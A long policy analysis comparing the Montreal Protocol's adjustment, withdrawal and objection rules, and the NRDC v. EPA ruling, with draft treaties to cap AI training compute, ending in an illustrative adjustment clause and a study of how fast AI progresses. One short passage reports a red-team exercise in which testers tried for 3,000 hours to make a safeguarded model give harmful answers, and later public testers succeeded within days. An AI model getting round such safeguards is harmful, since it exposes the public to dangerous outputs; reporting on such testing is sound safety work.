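A state that cannot accept an adjustment may withdraw under Article 19 of the Protocol. Churchill and Ulfstein note that it must first have been a party for at least four years. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the Depositary receives notice.

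A state can leave before a new limit applies if the timetable gives it enough time. The parties adopted the faster HCFC phase-out in September 2007. A party that gave notice the following month would have left in October 2008, more than four years before the freeze for developing countries began in 2013.

The Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 left states much less time to withdraw before the new controls applied. The first parties had joined on 1 January 1989, so they could not give notice of withdrawal before January 1993 or leave before January 1994, when the 25% limit on CFCs and the ban on halons took effect. A state that joined in mid-1991 could not have left until mid-1996, after the CFC ban had begun. The four-year rule matters less now because nearly all parties joined long ago.

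Helfer considers withdrawal a weak answer to the problem of consent, because leaving a treaty is often very difficult in practice. A state that withdraws also remains responsible for any breaches it committed as a party. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state would have to leave the whole treaty to escape a single adjustment, and a developing country would lose access to the Multilateral Fund.

The trade rules also make it harder to leave the treaty. Parties must not trade in controlled substances with non-parties, unless the Meeting of the Parties finds that a non-party is complying with the limits. Every possible supplier is now a party. A small country that imports all its refrigerants would therefore still have to obey the treaty's limits after leaving in order to buy controlled ones. A large producer with a home market could manage more easily outside the treaty, so the right to withdraw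 protects powerful states better than weak ones.

### Treaties that let a state object

Many treaties with fast amendment procedures make it easier than the Montreal Protocol does for a state to avoid a change it opposes. They use "tacit acceptance", under which a change takes effect after a set period unless enough states reject it. Often a single state can also exempt itself by objecting in time. Churchill and Ulfstein report that some writers call a power to bind the minority "legislative" and a power subject to objection "quasi-legislative".

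The table compares the Montreal Protocol with three treaties of the second kind: the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946), the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001), which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, and MARPOL (1973), which covers pollution from ships.

| Treaty | What the parties can change | Majority needed in a vote | What an objector can do |
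|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Limits on listed chemicals | Two-thirds, plus a majority in each group | Comply or withdraw |
| Whaling convention | The schedule of catch limits | Three-quarters | Object, normally within 90 days, and stay outside the change |
| Stockholm Convention | The lists of restricted chemicals | Three-quarters | Give notice within a year that it does not accept the change |
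| MARPOL | Technical rules in the annexes | Two-thirds | Declare before the change takes effect that it does not accept it |

Objection systems work well for governments that are slow but not opposed, because silence counts as acceptance. Under such a system, the Beijing Amendment could have bound the slowest states within months instead of fifteen years. States that object have to say so openly and explain their position to the others.

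The weakness of these systems is that the state whose conduct matters most may be the one that objects. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected, so the ban did not bind it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993 without breaking the convention. A similar right to object under the Montreal Protocol would have let a major CFC producer keep its factories open while others closed theirs.

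A right to object can also make states willing to delegate more. The Stockholm parties can add a new chemical to their lists without every state having to ratify it, whereas the Montreal parties cannot add one by adjustment. Helfer finds similar trade-offs across environmental treaties. When a majority can adopt an amendment, states usually have to ratify it before it binds them, whereas the parties usually adopt changes by consensus if those changes take effect through tacit acceptance.

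Majorities may also find it easier to call a vote when the losing states can opt out of the result. The whaling commission has voted many times, and in 2015 the Stockholm parties voted to restrict the wood preservative pentachlorophenol despite India's opposition. The Montreal parties cannot opt out of adjustments, and they have apparently never voted on one. The comparison suggests that the opt-out matters but doesn't prove it, because these treaties differ in many other ways.

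### How adjustments reach American law

An adjustment binds governments under international law, but companies usually have to follow it only once national law requires it, and national law can lag behind. In the Revised Laws of Saint Lucia, the list of adjustments that introduces the Protocol's text stops at the 1999 meeting. It therefore omits the HCFC timetable agreed in 2007, which has bound Saint Lucia internationally since May 2008, although a separate regulation may apply that timetable to local importers.

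The United States dealt with this problem in advance. When Congress wrote the Protocol's limits into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". Section 606 of the Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a faster phase-out schedule in any of these circumstances:

- Current scientific information indicates that a faster schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment.
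- The availability of substitutes makes a faster schedule practicable.
- The parties change the Protocol to control a substance more quickly than the Act does.

Under another provision, section 614, the stricter rule applies if the Act and the Protocol conflict. The Act allowed some CFC production until 2000, but after the Copenhagen meeting the EPA used its power to accelerate the phaseout, issuing a rule in December 1993 that moved the end date to 1996. Congress did not have to pass a new law, although the EPA had to invite public comments and anyone affected could challenge the rule in court.

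Congress can also stop the Act from following later adjustments, as it did for methyl bromide. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out the chemical on a schedule "not more stringent than" the Protocol's timetable as of 21 October 1998. If the parties had later brought the 2005 deadline forward, the adjustment would have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA could not have imposed the earlier date. Congress therefore keeps control over domestic law, but using that control may put the country in breach of the treaty.

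### NRDC v. EPA

The main American ruling on decisions of the parties is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed farmers more methyl bromide in 2005 than the parties' decisions on critical uses permitted.

Besides tonnages, those decisions contained instructions for governments to minimise each use and to take existing stocks into account before allowing new production. NRDC complained that the EPA had authorized the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply without subtracting the stocks companies already held, had let other users draw on those stocks, and had not considered whether growers could manage with less than the approved total. The EPA replied that it had respected the tonnages and that the rest of the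 decisions was only exhortation.

The court first had to decide whether NRDC could sue. It had earlier dismissed the case because the risk to the group's members seemed trivial. On rehearing, it considered estimates that the EPA's rule gave each person a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. Among nearly half a million members, that meant two to four cases, which the court found sufficient for NRDC to sue.

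NRDC still lost. The court held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The Protocol left the parties to agree on exemptions later, which the court called an "agreement to agree". The court viewed the decisions as filling gaps in the treaty, not interpreting its existing wording. It also noted that the other parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had neither criticised the United States nor started the Protocol's procedure for breaches.

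To illustrate its reasoning, the court imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. The court accepted that the President could carry out such agreements within existing law, but held that other countries would have to enforce them through negotiation.

The court also had a constitutional reason. If the decisions were law, it reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. By treating the decisions as political commitments, the court avoided deciding whether the Constitution permits either. A week later, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reported that this passage was attracting most of the attention.

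### What the ruling means for adjustments

The case concerned ordinary decisions, not an adjustment, as both sides agreed. Adjustments have a stronger legal basis in American law. Congress named them in the Clean Air Act, and Article 2(9) of the Protocol expressly makes them binding. They also replace numbers in the treaty itself, so a court could not easily treat them as side agreements. The D.C. Circuit described the 1997 adjustment, which set the methyl bromide ban, as part of the Protocol and did not question its legal force.

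Its constitutional doubts could still extend to adjustments. The parties adopt adjustments after ratification without a Senate vote, and an adjustment could bind the United States even if American delegates opposed it. An opponent could argue that section 606 lets a foreign majority write domestic law, because the EPA has to act once the Protocol changes. The government could answer that companies obey an EPA rule authorized by Congress, and that a statute may make a duty depend on a future event. The government's argument seems stronger as long as Congress limits the subject and can repeal the provision, but the ruling does not settle the matter.

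Senior Circuit Judge Edwards, who agreed with the outcome, called the holding "precise and limited" and stressed that the court had not decided whether an international tribunal's judgments bind the United States when it has promised to accept them. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) and held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice without legislation. Congress has already passed legislation for adjustments.

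The ruling also has little bearing on whether the United States had broken its international obligations, since an American court decides only what American law requires. No court has had to consider an adjustment that the United States voted against, because the parties have adopted every one by consensus. If states gave an AI treaty a similar procedure, Congress would have to choose whether regulators must follow each later change or may decide for themselves.

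## What would an adjustable control on frontier AI look like?

Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit the computation a developer may use to train a model, and most accept that somebody will have to revise the limit, but they differ on who. One draft requires the United States and China to agree, another lets a council of fifteen states decide by majority, and a third proposal leaves the choice to government testing institutes. Unlike Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, none of the three puts the limit to a binding vote of all the parties. Such a clause would be fairly easy to write for AI. Choosing which quantity it should adjust is harder, because computation is easy to count but a poor measure of danger.

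### Who changes the limit in existing proposals?

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

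An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would test permitted models and propose new thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore end such a stricter limit by withholding its consent.

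Other states could join but would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore, and amendments that the Council adopted would take effect without anyone else's ratification. A state that joined this way would therefore have less protection than an outvoted party to the Montreal Protocol, which has a vote and has to accept only changes to certain numbers. It could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sabotage or military force.

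*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), shares much of this text but distributes power more widely. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. If the council cannot reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six states could confirm a limit that binds every party, including the United States and China.

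Amendments to the same draft need the acceptance of every party. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A single objection therefore blocks the change for everyone, whereas a party that objects under the whaling convention exempts only itself.

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments have to agree before the rules can change. They also argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The same rule makes tightening harder. The Montreal Protocol needed a way to tighten its limit, which was mild at first, but their draft depends less on later tightening because it starts with a severe limit. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

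*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a new treaty. Under this treaty, developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. If the institutes found a model's risks unacceptable, governments would have to pause its development. This would give experts a power that the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has never had. The recommendations do not explain how institutes from different countries would settle a disagreement.

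Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is closer to the ozone model. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a limit of 10²¹ FLOP.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should raise an agreed compute limit. Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large data centre so far.

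Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limit. Governments might resist this because they could weigh the risks differently, for example by worrying more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping human control. Finke therefore leaves the decision to the parties, and suggests that only some of them could need to agree if unanimity proved too difficult.

| Proposal | Compute limit | Who changes it | Whose advice | Can a state refuse? |
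|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | US and China by consensus; technical head alone for 30 days | The technical body, which tests models | Council members can veto; others can only leave |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Fifteen-member council by majority; technical head alone for 30 days | The technical secretariat | Only by leaving |
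| Scholefield and colleagues | Oversight above a figure to be set | AI safety institutes | The institutes themselves | Not specified |
| Finke | A limit to be set | The parties by agreement | A new organisation | Yes, by withholding agreement or leaving |

The proposals also differ in what happens if the parties cannot agree. Under Finke's plan the limit would lapse unless the parties extended it, so a government that wanted no limit could just wait. Under the Montreal Protocol the existing timetable continues until the parties change it, which favours those content with the current rules.

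### What the proposals take from the ozone treaties

Finke's appendix on comparable agreements discusses only two features of the ozone treaties. One is the withdrawal clause, which no state has ever used. The other is the order in which governments acted, starting with research under the Vienna Convention and adding binding limits later under the Protocol. Finke reverses that order for AI because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did, so states would impose the limit first and work out the conditions for relaxing it later. The appendix does not mention adjustments, although an adjustment clause could deliver the gradual increases in the limit that Finke envisages.

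Scher and colleagues take their precedents for revising a treaty from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Outer Space Treaty. Of these, the Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the Montreal Protocol because it has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could borrow this distinction. Scholefield and colleagues use the UN climate convention as their main example of a treaty that leaves details to later protocols.

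The European Union's AI Act is a more direct precedent. It places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and lets EU officials update that figure. A 2023 American executive order and a Californian bill also let officials revise their thresholds, but President Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill. A legislature can take this power back if it dislikes the result, but an outvoted state cannot take it back from a treaty body, so the voting rule matters more in a treaty.

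### Why count compute?

A regulator can calculate the compute used in a training run from four quantities: the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer actually uses. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. If a developer runs 10,000 of them for 30 days at 40% of capacity, the total is:

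10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers. Inspectors who know what chips a data centre contains can check whether the training compute a developer declares is plausible, much as they could compare a factory's reported CFC output with its equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer can also calculate a run's compute before it begins, so governments can apply a compute limit before the model exists.

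An AI treaty would need counting rules, as the Protocol does. Chips can perform more operations per second if they use less precise numbers, so a developer could choose a number format that made its total operations look smaller. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or to include later training and the compute used to run it.

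The Protocol caps a country's annual total of controlled chemicals, whereas the AI proposals set a threshold for each model. Under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could lawfully train a hundred models at 9 × 10²³ FLOP but not one at 1.1 × 10²⁴, although the hundred would use about 80 times as much compute. A threshold for each model makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable single model, but it does not restrict the overall amount of AI development.

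A given amount of compute produces more capable AI as algorithms improve, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it and however much chemists learn. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by about two-thirds each year. According to the same research, the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone brought a 7.2-fold saving. After another saving of that size, a run of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the ban's threshold, could match one that had previously needed 10²⁴.

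In principle, the parties could give each training method a factor like a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, and multiply the number of training operations by it. A method that made training twice as efficient would have a factor of 2. But chemists could measure the properties of CFC-113 in any well-equipped laboratory, while AI companies keep their best methods secret, so the parties would be setting factors for methods their experts had never seen.

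Experts disagree about compute thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Some valued compute thresholds because outsiders can verify them, while others warned that developers could evade the thresholds or that the thresholds would soon become ineffective. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

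The right number is also uncertain. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes, and one for inspection can be lower than one for a ban. But the range also means that governments could not simply ask scientists for the right figure.

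### Could the parties adjust tests or safeguards instead?

A limit on what a model can do would target the harm more directly than a limit on compute. For instance, a treaty could ban the release of any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Finke points out that such a limit might never need relaxing, because it would restrict the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.

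Tests are also less reliable than chip counts. Small changes in a question's wording can significantly change a model's score, and the UK's institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The AI researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Two governments could therefore test the same model, get different results and each have a reasonable case.

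The third possibility is to adjust the safeguards that developers must use, such as protection against theft of the model or filters that block harmful answers. Other dangerous industries already have audited security standards. Some also have numerical targets. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. AI has no equivalent figure, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues identified the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk as a serious obstacle.

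Finke describes an attempt to measure how well one safeguard worked. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. The safeguard would therefore have passed if a treaty had required it to survive 3,000 hours of testing. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten questions within five days.

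The three quantities work best together. Compute can identify the models that need attention, tests can show which of those are dangerous, and safeguards can reduce the danger. Most survey participants also wanted several types of threshold with different purposes.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration modelled on Article 2(9), and its figures are examples. No government has proposed it. The clause assumes a treaty that requires independent tests for every model trained above a compute threshold, and stricter safeguards for models with certain test results.

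1. The parties may adjust the compute threshold in Annex A, the test results in Annex B that trigger stricter safeguards, the required level of each safeguard listed in Annex C, and the dates on which these apply.
2. An adjustment may not set the compute threshold below 10²⁴ FLOP or above 10²⁷ FLOP.
3. The parties shall base each adjustment on a finding that the technical panel has published within the previous six months. The panel shall estimate the least compute with which a developer could reach the results in Annex B, and shall report any disagreement among its members.
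4. The secretariat shall send proposals to all parties at least 60 days before the meeting that considers them.
5. The parties shall make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt an adjustment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the parties with large AI computing capacity and a majority of the others.
6. An adjustment binds all parties 90 days after the Depositary gives notice of it, unless the parties choose another date. A developer may finish a training run under the old threshold if it declared the run before the secretariat circulated the proposal.

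Paragraph 2 is stricter than the Protocol, which sets no minimum for its limits. A government that ratified the treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ would know that a majority could lower it to 10²⁴ but no further. This partly answers the objection that governments would be consenting in advance to whatever the majority chose. The risk is that new methods could make runs below 10²⁴ dangerous, and the parties would then need an amendment to cover them.

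Paragraph 3 deliberately limits the panel to a technical question, the least compute needed to reach a given result. TEAP has had the most influence on questions of this kind. The clause leaves the parties to decide how much risk to accept, because that is a political choice.

Paragraph 5 keeps the double majority but needs a new way to divide the parties. Suppose that 60 states vote, six with large computing capacity and 54 without. An adjustment would need 40 votes, including at least four of the six and 28 of the 54. The United States and China would need a third member of their group to block it. If the group contained only those two, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. With three members, any two could outvote the third. The definition of "large" would therefore determine whether a majority could bind a leading AI power, and governments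 would probably negotiate over it as hard as over the threshold.

The parties could instead revive the Protocol's 1987 rule and require the states in favour to hold at least half of the total computing capacity. Any country with more than half of the world's AI chips would then have a veto.

The exemption in paragraph 6 protects a company that is halfway through an expensive training run when the rules change. Without a cut-off date, it would cover every run that began before the new limit took effect, which would encourage companies to start early. The old HCFC timetable gave developing countries a similar incentive. The cut-off removes most of the incentive to start early, although a company that expected a proposal could still declare its runs in advance.

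Even a well-timed adjustment would not affect models that companies had already trained. People use up a stock of CFCs, but they can copy a model and run it indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept this for models that developers have released for anyone to download. Their draft restricts large-scale further training of those models but does not prohibit their use.

### What would still need an amendment?

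Under this clause a majority could change the numbers in the annexes but not the kinds of activity that the treaty controls.

| Change | Route |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or raise it again | Adjustment |
| Lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP | Amendment, because it is outside the fixed range |
| Apply stricter safeguards at a lower score on a listed cyberattack test | Adjustment |
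| Add a test for a danger that Annex B does not cover | Amendment |
| Require more hours of a listed security test | Adjustment |
| Limit the compute that companies use to run models | Amendment |
| Ban a type of AI research | Amendment |
| Let inspectors enter a new kind of site | Amendment |

If the panel found that developers could now reach the results in Annex B with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a party could propose a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Every party would have to test models above that level once the adjustment took effect. If the panel found that the main danger now came from running thousands of copies of an existing model, no adjustment would help. The parties would need an amendment, just as the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed the Kigali Amendment to control HFCs.

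Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this problem by letting its technical body redraw the boundary of forbidden research as well as change the compute thresholds, subject to the Council's veto. Redrawing that boundary would be like adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol without an amendment. It would let the rules follow the technology, but a government joining the agreement would have little idea what it might later have to ban. As a middle course, the treaty could list broad dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the parties add tests within each by adjustment.

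### Who could play TEAP's part?

Three international efforts already bring AI experts together, but none has a mandate to recommend a specific limit to governments.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned the report, which began at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers control the content. The report does not recommend policies, so it resembles the ozone treaty's scientific assessments more than TEAP's work on substitutes and costs.

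The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. Members serve three-year terms as individuals rather than government representatives. The panel has the strongest claim to represent the whole world, but its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which seems to rule out proposing a threshold. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include in a treaty.

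Government AI institutes have the most practical experience. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members test unreleased models, which neither of the other two bodies does. The American and British institutes, for example, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the institutes' staff work for their governments, and the network cannot set limits for anyone.

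| Body | Mandate | Independence | Power to recommend a specific limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Review evidence on general-purpose AI | Writers control the text; governments nominate advisers | None; it avoids policy recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Assess AI's risks, benefits and effects, outside military uses | Members serve as individuals; the General Assembly appoints them | None; its reports must be non-prescriptive |
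| Network of AI institutes | Improve and compare methods of testing | Institutes belong to governments | None as a network; institutes can advise their own governments |
| TEAP, for comparison | Answer the ozone parties' technical and economic questions | Members serve as individuals, though many work for industry | Can give technical recommendations when the parties ask |

The institutes could measure what models can do, and the UN panel could make the results more acceptable to countries without an institute. Under their present mandates, neither could do everything TEAP does. TEAP can answer precise questions because the parties to a treaty ask them and have agreed to consider the answers. An AI treaty would probably need to create its own panel and give it a right to information from companies, since published research would not show how much compute the latest methods need.

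China's place would be the hardest to settle. It was not a founding member of the network, and in early 2025 it had no single official institute, although researchers identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Findings by American and British testers would be a weak basis for binding China, as Chinese findings would be for binding the United States and Britain. Institutes may also be unable to examine the most sensitive models from other countries, so Scholefield and colleagues expect them to need a way to recognise one another's results. A treaty panel could require two institutes from rival states to repeat each important test, at least on models already released.

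The panel would also have to decide what role to give people who work for AI companies. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and saw conflicts of interest as a major difficulty because companies may understate risks. Under a clause like Article 2(9), only governments vote, so other groups could take part only through the panel. The survey is a limited guide to who should sit on the panel, because more than two-thirds of the people invited to respond belonged to the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The questions were also written on the assumption that thresholds of some kind were worth having.

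In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the same technical body would test models, propose new limits and impose them as emergency limits for thirty days. This would save time, but the body would then be the main source of evidence on whether its own emergency limits had been necessary. The Montreal Protocol assigns these tasks to separate bodies.

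## Would the procedure be fast enough for AI?

An ordinary adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect. That is quick for a treaty, but on recent trends, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows roughly four to seventeen times in a year. Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same ability, so a compute threshold that was right when a government proposed it could be several times too high when it took effect. An AI treaty could save months by shortening its notice periods and cover the remaining gap with temporary limits. But these measures would give governments less time to check the evidence or take the decision away from most of them.

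### The least time an adjustment takes

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal circulates | At least 6 months | 6 months |
| The MOP adopts it | A few days | 6 months |
| The Depositary notifies the parties | 42 days in 2018, 60 days in 1995–96 | 7½ to 8 months |
| The parties wait for it to take effect | 6 months, unless they choose another date | 13½ to 14 months |

If the Depositary sent the notice on the day of the vote, the total would be twelve months. Other treaties have been far slower. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

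The total doesn't include the time the experts' work takes. An adjustment that needed a new full assessment would take more than two years, because the parties must convene the panels a year before the assessment. But the parties can rely on an existing assessment, and narrower studies are faster. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) took about six months to produce its latest funding estimate.

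Missing a deadline adds more delay than any of these steps. If the MOP met every November, proposals would have to circulate by May. If experts then discovered a new danger in June 2027, the parties could not adopt a limit until November 2028, and it would take effect in about July 2029, 25 months after the discovery.

The parties could drop the second six months without changing the treaty, by choosing an earlier date for adjustments to take effect. They have not used this power to save much time, since even the fastest set of adjustments took effect 224 days after adoption.

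### How far AI moves in a year

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR (2026) calculated how quickly this horizon doubled in each of three periods. The growth figures below are calculated from those doubling times.

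| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 9.6-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 28-fold |

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the length of tasks AI can do, which is eightfold growth in a year. At that rate, if the best model could do a five-hour task when a proposal was circulated, the best model could do a 40-hour task when the limit took effect a year later.

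These measurements are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 729. The doubling time is probably more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

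It is also unclear how much the tests show about ordinary work. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models still did worse at those that needed judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

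Companies' internal records suggest much lower abilities than benchmarks do. The writer Ramez Naam used such records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate the length of research task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks would have been 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

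Even so, the internal figures are rising fast enough to change considerably during a fourteen-month procedure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's trend is probably the better guide where success is easy to check, as with many cyberattacks, and the internal figures are better for messier work.

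Progress may also be speeding up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed has doubled, a one-year procedure now spans as much progress at Anthropic as a two-year procedure would have before.

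### A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because the panel finds that a dangerous model needs at least that much compute. A year later, developers have better methods and need less. To keep the same model out of reach, the parties must divide the threshold by the gain in efficiency.

Estimates of that gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

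| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because an adjustment cannot set the threshold below 10²⁴ FLOP under the illustrative clause. The parties would need an amendment after about four years if the yearly gain were threefold, but almost as soon as their first adjustment took effect if it were sixtyfold.

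Adjusting the threshold every year would not be enough to keep up. If each new limit reflected the evidence at the time of the proposal and took effect a year later, it would be one year out of date at the start and two years out of date just before the next limit replaced it. With a threefold annual gain, the threshold would be 3 times too high at first and 9 times too high by the end. With a sixfold gain, it would be 6 and then 36 times too high. The parties could avoid this by basing the threshold on the compute they expect developers to need while the limit is in force, but they would then have to agree on a forecast.

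A forecast of gains in algorithmic efficiency would be hard to defend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures these gains by taking a level of ability, finding at least three later models that reached it with less compute, and fitting a line through them. A panel using this method would have to wait for those models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also casts doubt on a single yearly rate. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For very small training runs, the paper finds that the gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. Another change like that could make a threshold obsolete between two meetings.

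Delay matters more for a ban than for an inspection rule. The largest training runs have probably already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and their compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a treaty only required tests above 10²⁶ FLOP, the most powerful models would stay above the threshold, and a late adjustment would leave untested the models of smaller developers who had caught up with last year's leaders. Under a ban, the best legal model would improve every year, because developers could use better methods just below the threshold.

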